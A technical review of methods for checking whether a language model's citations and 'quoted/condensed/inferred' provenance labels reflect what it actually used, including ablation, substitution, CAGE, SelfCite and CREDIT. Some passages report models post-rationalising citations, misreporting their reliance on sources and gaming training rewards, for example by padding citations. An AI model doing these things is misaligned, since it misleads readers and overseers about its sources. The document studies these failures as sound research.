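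The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the detectors need probabilities that closed models do not fully expose. Substitution needs only text, and Wu and colleagues used it on closed models in *ClashEval*. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus kept its answer in 59% of cases, GPT-4o in 33% and Llama-3 in 21%. The closest figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 13%, its rate for facts it could recall unaided. The figures are not directly comparable because many of the *ClashEval* edits were extreme, with some values ten times too large. Still, they suggest that rates can be higher than those found for small models.

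Abbas and colleagues also conclude that a detector reading the model's state while it writes measures the wrong quantity, because the passages are already in its context. But they tested only output probabilities, and they acknowledge that attention or hidden states (the vectors inside the network) could contain more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, report that hidden states do contain more. They trained simple classifiers (probes) on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified answers as coming from memory or from context with an F1 of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes.

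Brink and colleagues use training data in which the passage never contradicts the model's memory. To get an answer from memory, they chose a name the model could recall and removed it from the passage. To get an answer from context, they chose a name the model could not recall and left it in the passage. They argue that studies based on contradictory passages confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves the contradiction. This objection also applies to counterfactual substitution.

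But their design also makes the task easier, because only one source is available in each example. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the name is in the prompt, rather than whether the model used it. Classifiers that read only the text reached an F1 of 0.65–0.68. However, the probes also worked on questions from other datasets and on contradictory passages, which makes a purely superficial cue less likely. Neither design provides labels for the ordinary case, in which the model remembers a fact that the passage also states.

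## Testing sentences labelled as inferred

Ablation and substitution are harder to interpret when a fact is inferred, because no passage states it. Even GenProve labels inferences poorly.

Suppose a model correctly labels a sentence "inferred from A and B". If the model had no other source for the conclusion, it should need both passages to reach it.

### Two passages that work only together

Suppose the context contains only passage A, which gives the opening year as 1932, and passage B, which gives the closing year as 2007. The answer begins, "The bridge was in use for 75 years." Suppose the logit of this sentence is 4 with both passages present and −4 otherwise. Deleting either passage lowers the logit by 8, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 8. Adding either one to an empty context changes nothing. The pattern is reversed when two passages, such as A and C, repeat the same date and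 the sentence needs only that date. Adding either one to an empty context then raises the logit, but deleting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the date.

The weights of a linear surrogate cannot show this difference, since they are 4 in both situations, but its predictions can:

| Passages left | Inference, true logit | Inference, predicted | Repeated fact, true logit | Repeated fact, predicted |
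|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | −4 | −6 | −4 | −2 |

The predictions differ because the intercept is −6 for the inference and −2 for the repeated fact. The algorithm in *ContextCite* returns the weights and discards the intercept.

Keeping the intercept would help a little. Adding it to the weights gives the prediction for the full context, 2 or 6, which an auditor can compare with the true value of 4. But this comparison can miss errors that cancel. If passage C is also present, the inference needs B and either A or C. The weights are then 6 for B and 2 each for A and C, with an intercept of −6. The formula is exactly right for the full context but wrong by 4 when only B is left.

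It is safer to test the pair directly. With ℓ as the log-probability of the sentence, compute

J(A, B) = ℓ(both) − ℓ(without A) − ℓ(without B) + ℓ(without either)

This takes three passes in addition to the original. J is 4.0 for the inference and −4.0 for the repeated fact. The label includes the pair to test, so there is no need to search every pair.

J also distinguishes inference from combining two stated facts. "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 2007" needs both passages too, but the model has inferred nothing. Passage A affects the probability of one year and passage B that of the other, and because the log-probabilities of tokens add up, J is 0. This result depends on the scale, and the same calculation with the logit of the whole sentence's probability would give 3.3.

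Log-probabilities can also mislead when each passage makes the same fact more credible. If each adds 4 to a logit that starts at −4, their effects are independent in logits, but J, computed from log-probabilities, is −2.65. It therefore helps to check single tokens too. In a true inference, "75" should depend on both passages, whereas in the condensed sentence each year should depend on only one.

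### An early test for combined sentences

In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) looked for words that a model could produce only by combining sentences. They studied versions of BART, an earlier language model, fine-tuned to summarise news articles from two datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. For each token of a summary, they gave the model the preceding summary text and one sentence of the article at a time. If no single sentence made the token probable, they called the token "context-hard".

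They then tried every pair of sentences. A token counted as fusion if each sentence alone gave it a probability below 0.5 and some pair raised that probability by at least 0.5. This happened in 16.7% of cases on CNN/DM and 6.0% on XSum. Usually one sentence was enough. On CNN/DM, the best single sentence gave three quarters of the tokens a probability of at least 0.95.

For one article about a mountain biker, the model gave "UCI", the name of the event's organiser, a probability of at most 0.16 based on any single sentence, but 0.71 based on two sentences together. The article never mentioned the UCI, so the name must have come from training. In another case, the model combined a sentence about the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin with one about her horse's retirement, and wrote that Dujardin was retiring. That claim depended on both sentences but was false. A joint ablation can therefore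 confirm that a model combined two passages, but not that its conclusion follows from them.

Most of the cases that Xu and Durrett inspected occurred at the start of a summary, where the model was selecting a topic rather than making an inference. Several sentences on the same topic can jointly make that topic a likely opening, even if the summary then takes its facts from just one of them. For a provenance label, it seems better to measure joint dependence at the token that carries the conclusion, such as "75", because the topic is already fixed by then.

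### When the answer already contains a premise

In the original bridge answer, the sentence about 75 years comes second, after "The bridge opened in 1932." Ablation changes the passages but leaves that first sentence in place, so with A deleted, the model can still take 1932 from its own answer and subtract it from 2007. A therefore scores close to zero while B keeps its high score, and a correct label appears to be wrong about A. The same thing happens in *ContextCite*'s example of the man born in 1990.

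An earlier sentence of the answer thus acts as another copy of the fact, like passage C. Deleting A together with the first sentence should show that the second sentence depends on the opening year. A separate ablation of the first sentence then shows whether the year came from A. However, deleting the first sentence also leaves "It" in the second with nothing to refer to.

Editing avoids that problem. An experimenter could change 1932 to 1942 in the first sentence, leave the passages unchanged, and compare the probabilities of "65" and "75" in the second. If "65" becomes more probable, the model is using the date in its own answer.

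Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes this kind of dependence more common. The reasoning may already contain "2007 − 1932 = 75", and the final sentence may need only that line. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore score the parts of the prompt and the earlier parts of the output in the same way. Their method, AttriCoT, predicts the average log-probability per token of output sentence t as

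γₜ + Σ αₛₜxₛ + Σ βᵣₜyᵣ

where xₛ is 1 if part s of the prompt is present, yᵣ is 1 if earlier output sentence r is present, and both are 0 otherwise. Deleting one part and running the model once gives new probabilities for every later sentence. The number of passes is therefore about the number of parts, even though the method scores every pair.

The team tested AttriCoT on reasoning by four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They deleted the highest-ranked parts of the reasoning and measured how far the log-probability of a later sentence fell. On GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, AttriCoT did better than an existing ablation method that compares whole distributions. The team also asked each model to rank the parts that had mattered most for each of its own sentences. Even with the better of two prompts, these rankings scored 40–54% as high as AttriCoT's. The test favours AttriCoT,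 which measures the effects of deletions directly, but the gap still suggests that the labels models give their own sentences may be unreliable.

In a second version, the team added an equal number of random deletions of two parts at once. This improved the scores on GSM8K by less than 1%. The formula has no term for a pair, so these deletions can only refine the individual weights. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations are limited and mention Boolean functions as an alternative. One such function is "A and B", which is the kind needed to test an inferred label.

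### Tracing influence back to the passages

Suppose the second sentence of the answer depends on the first, and the first depends on A. To give A a score for the second sentence, someone has to combine these two results. CAGE, the method introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, does this in three steps:

1. Score each generated sentence against the whole prompt and all earlier generated sentences, using any attribution method.
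2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each sentence add up to 1.
3. For every path from a prompt sentence to the sentence of interest, multiply the scores along the path, and then add up the paths.

If W is the table of normalised scores, the total influence is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. W covers direct influence, W² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because influence runs only from earlier text to later text.

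In the bridge example, suppose the first sentence gets all its influence from A, and the second gets half from B and half from the first sentence. A has no direct influence on the second sentence, but its indirect influence through the first is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A and B now have equal scores, as they should if the label is correct.

Walker and Ewetz, who developed CAGE, tested it with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to short maths problems and traced the final answer back to the prompt. They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With scores from simple ablation, CAGE raised coverage from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. With integrated gradients, the gains were smaller, and coverage fell slightly on two of the four models. CAGE also did better in every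 deletion test they ran on the maths problems and two other datasets.

At a coverage of 0.44, more than half of the relevant sentences still fall outside the expected range. The measure also assumes that every relevant sentence should matter about equally to the model, which may not be true.

CAGE has a more serious problem with sentences that came from memory. Its scores for each sentence must add up to 1, so a sentence that barely depended on the prompt passes on as much credit as one that depended on it completely. If 1932 came from the model's memory and A had only a tiny effect on the first sentence, normalisation could still turn that effect into a score close to 1. CAGE would then attribute the 75 years to A. As with AT2, an extra pass without the context would detect this.

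Influence also does not always pass along a chain. The second sentence might depend on the first only for what "It" refers to, but CAGE would still pass credit back to the source of the date. A similar effect occurs in one of the paper's examples, where a model had to list facts from its prompt. For two of the listed facts, CAGE also credited a third fact that the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz see this as evidence that the model was avoiding repetition. That may well be a real dependence, but a reader would not expect a provenance label to include it.

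Conversations with tools contain longer chains of inference. In an airline example from *Tokengeist*, an agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent inferred this several turns earlier from the customer's illness and an insurance field in a booking record. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. *Tokengeist* calls this failure "provenance collapse" and repeats the attribution at each earlier turn until it reaches something the user or the system wrote.

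In one set of airline and retail conversations, recursion with two attention-based methods raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. Claims with several sources remained the hardest. For plain attention, recursion raised the F1 for links between turns from 23% to 52%. The pruning rule may contribute to the difficulty, because at each turn the program keeps only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest. If one premise of an inference scored 8 and the other 6, the program would drop the second, although the conclusion needs both.

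Language models produced the reference answers for this benchmark, and people checked only a sample. The results therefore measure agreement with a plausible account of each conversation. *Tokengeist* states that they do not measure agreement with the model's internal causes.

### Removing a step and writing the next one again

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether a target sentence in a model's reasoning depended on an earlier sentence. They deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others before the target, and had the model write the target again. The model always picked its most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new target sentences from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence,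 and a rating of 8 or more meant that it did not. They excluded cases with ratings in between.

Regeneration cannot test the sentence immediately before the target. If that sentence is deleted, the model writes it again, because everything before it is unchanged. In the bridge answer, the sentence with the opening year comes immediately before the one with the 75 years, so their relation can be tested by keeping the second sentence fixed and scoring it, but not by regeneration.

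One study tested 80 people with university degrees, using 50 questions made from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 15 GSM8K problems. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

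One example suggests why the task was so hard. In the problem, James ran three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would naturally choose the one that restated the length of the sprints. Deleting the restatement presumably had no effect because the problem already gave the length. Deleting the "Hmm" remark led the model to write a different next sentence.

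The experiment therefore mixes two kinds of dependence. A sentence can influence what the model goes on to talk about, or it can supply the content of what the model says. The label "Inferred from A and B" concerns the content. To test that separately, an experimenter can keep the words "It was in use for" and measure how the next token changes when a sentence is removed. The low accuracy still matters for provenance labels, because annotators judge inferences by reading. They can say whether a conclusion follows from two sentences, but Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that they can tell which sentences the model needed.

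### Expected patterns for each label

These results suggest a different pattern for each kind of label. The table assumes that the fact does not appear in another passage or in an earlier sentence of the answer and, except in the last row, that the model has not memorized it from training.

| How the sentence arose | All passages deleted | One source deleted | Only one source kept | A fact in one source changed |
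|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted from A | Probability falls, even at words that carry no facts | Same | Holds | New fact appears in A's wording |
| Condensed from A | Probability falls, mainly at words that carry facts | Same | Holds | New fact appears in the model's own wording |
| Inferred from A and B | Probability of the conclusion falls | Same | Stays low | Conclusion changes to a value that neither passage states |
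| Stated from memory | Holds | Holds | Holds | No change |

The table is a synthesis, and none of the experiments described so far tests it as a whole. The closest precedent is Xu and Durrett's map of BART's choices. They compared the full summariser with the same summariser without the article and with a general language model, also without the article. On XSum, all three made similar predictions for 17.6% of tokens, often function words or predictable names such as "Obama" after "Barack". For 69.6% of tokens, neither model without the article could reproduce the full summariser's prediction. The map separates dependence on the article from knowledge gained in training, but not quotation from condensation.

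A proper test of the table would need sentences whose origins are known. One could invent facts, so that the model cannot have memorised them, and ask it to quote some, condense others and draw conclusions from pairs. The row for condensation is probably the least reliable, because a condensed sentence may keep much of its source's phrasing. If a sentence condenses two passages, keeping only one of them will also leave its probability low, and J is then needed to distinguish the sentence from an inference.

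### Hard cases

Suppose a passage on Descartes contains the line "I think, therefore I am", and a model writes the line with the label "quoted from" that passage. String matching confirms that the words appear there. If an experimenter deletes the passage, the model will probably be less likely to start the quotation, because nothing else brings up the line. But any large model can finish the line after "I think, therefore", even without the passage. So the passage may have prompted the quotation while the model produced most of the wording from memory.

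Xu and Durrett observed the same thing on a smaller scale. One summary repeated an article's description of the footballer Danny Welbeck as "man of the match". The general language model gave "match" a probability of 0.99 without the article as input. It gave "Jenner" the same probability after "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", which suggests that its training data included that story. Xu and Durrett found 3–4% of the CNN/DM validation and test examples in a common collection of training text, although they could not confirm that BART had been trained on it.

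Changing a word in the passage can show that the model copied. If the passage is changed to read "I think, therefore I was" and the model reproduces the error, it took the wording from the passage. If the model writes the usual version, the result is ambiguous, because it may have read the altered line and corrected it.

A model can also label a verbatim sentence as inferred. Suppose passage D says "It was in use for 75 years", A and B are still in the context, and the model writes the same words but labels them "inferred from A and B". The string match with D suggests that the label is wrong, but the model may have done the subtraction. Either D alone or A and B together are enough for the model to write the sentence, so deleting any one passage has no effect. A linear surrogate gives D a weight of 6 and A and B a weight of 2 each. The earlier case with C had the same three weights, but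 B, which had the 6, was indispensable there, while D is only sufficient here.

Substitution gives a clearer result. If the experimenter changes the figure in D to 70 and the model now writes 70, the model is following D. If it still writes 75, it probably calculated that figure, provided that it cannot recall 75 from training. As with other edits, the conflict between the two figures may itself change which source the model uses.

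In the last case, the model infers a sentence from A, which is in the context, and from its memory that the bridge closed in 2007. It writes that the bridge was in use for 75 years and labels the sentence "inferred from A". Deleting A lowers the sentence's probability, and A alone is sufficient, so the ablation results match those for a quotation or a condensed sentence. An entailment model should find that A does not imply the sentence, because A does not give the closing year. When a passage is sufficient under ablation but does not imply the sentence, the language model has either misread the passage or added something from memory.

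Editing A can distinguish these explanations. If the edited A gives the opening year as 1951 and the model now answers 56 years, it must have subtracted 1951 from 2007, a year that appears nowhere in the context. The label "inferred from A" correctly identified the source of the opening year, which a reader can check, but omitted the model's reliance on 2007, which a reader can't check against the context.

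## Auditing, training or replacing the labels

An auditor can use these checks to estimate how often a system's provenance labels are wrong. A product can use them to flag individual sentences, and a program can use them to assign labels without prompting the model for them. These uses need very different levels of accuracy, and a check that raises mostly false alarms can still estimate a system's error rate well.

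### Estimating an error rate with a weak check

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 labelled sentences and 10% of the labels are wrong, though the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor's check flags 60% of the wrong labels (a sensitivity of 0.6) and passes 85% of the right ones (a specificity of 0.85).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Label right | 135 | 765 | 900 |
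| All | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 195 flags are correct, a precision of 31%. By the break-even rule for warnings, showing these flags to readers is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

To estimate the error rate, the auditor doesn't need to know which flags are correct. If π is the share of wrong labels, then

flag rate = 0.6π + 0.15(1 − π)

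and solving for π gives

π = (0.195 − 0.15) / (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.10

False alarms make the result for any single sentence unreliable, but their total across the whole sample is predictable, so the auditor can subtract it.

The weak check needs a larger sample than a perfect one would. With 1,000 sentences, sampling error alone gives its estimate a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 the margin is 1.7 points. A perfect check would reach the 5.5-point margin with about 116 sentences. If experts can review that many, a manual audit may be better, although a program can repeat its check every week.

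These margins assume that the auditor knows the check's error rates exactly. If the check flags 10% of correct labels on this text instead of the assumed 15%, it raises 150 flags and the estimated share of wrong labels is zero. If it flags 20% of them, the estimate is 20%. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate less, since a true sensitivity of 0.5 would give 7.8%. When few labels are wrong, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into sentences whose labels are known to be correct.

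The error rates also have to be measured on text similar to the text being audited. The entropy detector that Abbas and colleagues tested was less accurate on facts the model already knew than on other facts. An auditor who calibrated it on obscure facts and then applied it to famous ones would put the wrong error rates into the formula. Quoted, condensed and inferred sentences probably need separate calibration for the same reason.

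### A practical audit

It makes sense to run the cheapest checks first.

| Step | Claim tested | Work per sentence | Access needed | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | The words occur in the source | Almost none | Answer and passages | Yes |
| Entailment | Support | One run of a separate model | Answer and passages | Yes |
| Ablation | Dependence | About four forward passes | Control of the context, probability of a given text | Only by writing new answers |
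| Substitution, on a sample | Origin | One edit and one new answer | Control of the context, text output | Yes |

String matching applies only to sentences labelled as quoted. If the label is defined to mean verbatim quotation, a missing match shows that the label is wrong. Wei and colleagues, however, define quotation to include close paraphrase. For labels like theirs, the auditor can report the share of exact matches and pass the other sentences to the entailment step.

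For entailment, the auditor should give the model all the cited passages together, because an inference may need several of them. A larger model is probably worth the extra computation for sentences with dates or figures, since the small models that Abbas and colleagues used seem to have missed contradictory years.

The ablation step needs the probability of the sentence with the full context, without the cited passages, with only the cited passages, and with no passages. If an inferred label cites two passages, the step also requires removing each one separately. According to Abbas and colleagues, closed frontier models do not expose these probabilities. For those models, the auditor can instead delete the cited passage and ask the question again.

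Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on eleven frontier models in *Did the Model Use That?*. They removed a user's suggested answer and collected four new answers to each question. One new answer usually gave the same verdict as all four, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though they note that this figure is somewhat optimistic because the one answer was among the four. Their questions had short answers. For a long answer, someone has to find the sentence in the new version that corresponds to the original sentence. Some material, such as a tool's output halfway through an agent's work, is also hard to remove without changing the task.

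Substitution takes the most effort because someone has to choose a false value and make sure that no clue to the true one remains, but an auditor can estimate a rate from a sample. If the auditor edits 300 claims and a fifth are undecidable, 240 are left, and a measured rate of 8% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The result applies only to claims with a fact that can be swapped.

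The samples for ablation and substitution should include sentences that passed the earlier steps, because post-rationalised citations usually pass string matching and entailment. It is also better to report a separate error rate for each claim than a combined one, since a label can be right about support but wrong about origin.

An outsider who uses a product with built-in search may not be able to delete or edit passages. In that case, they can check only wording and support, unless the provider offers a way to set the context.

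### SelfCite: training on ablation

Someone who can run ablations can also train a model with them. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues reward a model for citing sentences that are both necessary and sufficient for what it wrote. In the notation used earlier for ablation, the reward for citing the sentences E is their necessity minus their shortfall:

reward(E) = [ℓ(C) − ℓ(C without E)] + [ℓ(E) − ℓ(C)] = ℓ(E) − ℓ(C without E)

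The term for the full context cancels, so each candidate citation takes two forward passes. In the bridge example, where passages A and C both give the opening date and the model does not know it from training, the rewards are:

| Cited passages | Reward |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| A and C | 4.0 |
| A, B and C | 4.0 |
| B | −4.0 |

A alone is a good citation, but it gets a lower reward than citing both copies of the date. Adding the irrelevant passage B doesn't lower the reward, so the formula by itself does not discourage padding. If the model knows the date from training, all the rewards are close to zero and don't favor any citation.

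Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on annotated citations. The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N selection. After the model writes its answer, a program samples ten alternative citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. On average, only 4.8 of the ten were distinct. The program excludes citations totaling more than 384 tokens unless they come from a single sentence, and it never changes the answer.

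The team then trained the model to write the better citations itself, to avoid this extra work for every answer. For each of 2,000 questions, they built pairs of responses with the same statements, one with the model's original citations and the other with the selected ones. They used a preference-training method called SimPO to make the response with the selected citations more probable relative to the original.

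The team tested the results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries with long contexts:

| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to cite | 19.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B, preference training | 77.9 | 106 |
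| LongCite-8B, both | 79.1 | 95 |

Preference training hardly affected the correctness of the answers. The team also tried training without annotated citations. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 11,000 examples labelled by ContextCite, which gave an F1 of 65.7. Adding preference training and selection raised the F1 to 71.5.

The training improved how well the citations support the model's statements, as judged by GPT-4o from the cited text. Chuang and colleagues describe their method as teaching a model contributive attribution, which identifies the text a statement depended on, but the benchmark measures corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. Training a model on dependence evidently helps it choose better supporting passages. Showing that it also reports its own dependence more accurately would take an ablation or substitution test on its new citations.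 The reward does not depend on the type of label, so it cannot teach a model when to write "quoted" and when to write "inferred".

### CREDIT: training a model to report its own dependence

In their method, CREDIT, Zhou and colleagues train a model to end each answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and lists the supplied information that the answer depends on, or "none". The information might be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.

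The training labels come from a removal test. Suppose a user suggests that the bridge opened in 1932 and the model gives that year. The team removes the suggestion and samples four new answers. They label the suggestion influential if at most one answer is 1932, and not influential if three or four are. They discard cases with exactly two. They then correct the "RELIED ON" line to match the result, leave the model's reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected response.

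Zhou and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential pieces of information that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Chance is 0.5. Without special training, the eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions that included a user's suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

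CREDIT raised the scores of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on the main test, and to about 0.8 on the larger set. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the team shuffled the training labels among the examples, so its gain with the correct labels came from more than learning the format. The most relevant test for provenance labels used passages that argue for false answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 65% of the cases where the passage had made no difference. After training, it did so in 21–38%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84.

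A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it can achieve part of this success. It scored 0.76–0.89 on all answers, and with two conflicting pieces of information it matched or outperformed the trained models. The statement is more informative than the rule when the answer agrees with the suggestion, because the rule then always produces the same result. The three main CREDIT models scored 0.69–0.82 on such answers. These are also the cases that matter for provenance, since a cited passage normally agrees with the sentence that cites it.

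The training did not always transfer. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score for reporting its dependence on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even with the full training, it named a note in the system prompt in only 2% of the cases where the note had determined its answer.

"None" means that the model would probably have given the same answer without the passage, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model ignored the passage. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passage even for facts it knew. CREDIT's removal test would mostly give "none" for such facts, even though changing the passage changes the answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure internal reliance and recommend using the statements alongside external audits.

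*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) has a similar aim and uses reinforcement learning. The training rewards the model when its explanation mentions a factor that changed its decision, or leaves out one that did not. Zhou and colleagues tried a variant with this reward, and its performance stayed at chance, but they left out parts of the original set-up and draw no conclusion about the method.

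### When the check becomes the training target

A model can get a higher reward in ways its designers did not intend. SelfCite's preferred citations were slightly longer than the originals, and at first the model learned mainly to cite more. On HotpotQA, its F1 fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5, and the average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153. Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations, so that length no longer distinguished the two responses, and F1 rose to 71.5. But when they used 8,000 training pairs instead of 2,000, it fell to 64.4, with citations of 195 tokens.

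Other rewards have similar side effects. When Wei and colleagues trained GenProve without the reward for matching the reference answer, its F1 on the labels rose from 51.2 to 60.3, but its answers became much less like the references. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite table cells as evidence for their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.977 for faithfulness with the full method and 0.117 without the faithfulness reward. Without that reward, the model still produced well-formed citations to real cells, but it chose the cells almost at random.

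The researchers noticed these failures because they had a second measure, and it got worse. Errors that the check cannot detect are more dangerous. In the audit example, suppose the developer trains on the check until the 60 wrong labels it used to catch are all correct. The 40 that it missed are still wrong, and it still misses them. It now raises only false alarms, on 15% of the 960 correct labels, or 144 flags. The formula gives

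(0.144 − 0.15) / 0.45 = −0.013

or slightly less than zero. The true error rate is 4%. Training has improved the system, but the audit no longer shows how many errors remain, because the old sensitivity of 0.6 does not apply to them. To recalibrate the check, the auditor has to find wrong labels by some other method.

Avoiding such rewards would not solve the problem, because rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan adapted the planted-phrase test that Wallat and colleagues had used on Command R+: they copied four words from a cited sentence in the model's answer, added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and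 asked the question again.

The original Qwen model's citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which are all based on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses web text, it moved for only 2.9%. None of the agents did detectably better, and one did 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. As with Command R+, that overstates the result, because a citation that moves after the change may have been faithful before it. They acknowledge that citing the altered passage could also count as following the instructions.

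They propose using the test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. The test needs only text and string matching, so it is practical. But the planted words are always at the end of a passage, so a model might learn not to cite passages that end abruptly. It would then pass the test while still choosing its citations after the fact.

Ordinary preference training may also lead models to invent references by rewarding answers that look supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests this by comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of training.

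As a safeguard, developers can keep at least one kind of check out of training. For example, a developer who trains with ablation could audit with substitution on documents the model has not seen. The two checks miss some of the same errors, so it is still useful to have people review a small sample.

### Assigning labels without the model's report

If a model's own labels need this much checking, a program could ignore them and derive labels from the checks. Ablation requires no self-report. On LongBench-Cite, it did far better than asking a Llama model to cite without training it to do so, but LongCite-8B, which was trained on annotated citations, did better still.

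*Reading Citations from Attention* replaces written citations with a signal from inside the model. On 200 sample questions, its program looks for the one attention head that most consistently attends to the source sentence closest in meaning to what the model is writing. The model then answers new questions without any instruction to cite. For each clause of the answer, the program adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and cites those with more than half as much as the top one. It cites nothing if

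highest share of attention − H / log M

is −0.7 or less, where H is the entropy of the attention over the M source sentences.

The method scored 82.7–86.4 on LongBench-Cite, depending on the model, and takes very little extra computation. It requires access to the attention weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it. The threshold also looks lenient. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 of 100 sentences, the value for each is 0.05 − 0.65 = −0.60, and the program cites all 20. A more basic limitation is that a high score does not establish that the cited sentences caused the answer, because the program selects the head by similarity of meaning and GPT-4o judges whether the citations support the answer.

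Ablation tests the cause, but the result is often a poor label for a reader. In the ferry example, a reader who saw the misread passage cited would assume it supported the date. So a program that assigned labels by ablation would also need to check whether the cited passage supports the claim.

Ablation also doesn't reliably separate quotation from paraphrase. String matching can identify verbatim quotations, and the untested patterns for condensed and inferred sentences might help identify the rest.

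The most common difficulty is probably masking, which occurs when the model could give the passage's information from memory. If the bridge is famous, a program that relied on ablation alone would label its opening date as coming from memory or leave it uncited, although passage A states it. The model's own label, "quoted from A", would be more useful to the reader, even if the model had produced the date from memory and only then chosen A.

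Self-assigned labels have other practical advantages. The model produces them with the answer, and they add only a few tokens. They also suggest which passages to test, which helps because searching a long context for sources takes many passes through the model. Chuang and colleagues credit much of SelfCite's lead over ContextCite to this difference, since SelfCite only has to rank citations that the model has proposed. However, the labels' accuracy varies widely between models and is often poor without special training.

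Having a program write the final labels therefore seems better than replacing the labels entirely. The model would propose sources, and the program would write each label from the checks it had run, describing what the model used only after testing it. For the opening date of a famous bridge, the label might read, "Supported by A. The model gives the same date without it." A user of a closed model might see only "Supported by A", perhaps with a note that the wording matches.

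Such a label would not distinguish condensed sentences from inferred ones, which human annotators also find hard to do. But an entailment model could be used to test whether one passage implies the sentence or several are needed together, so the reader would know how much there is to check.
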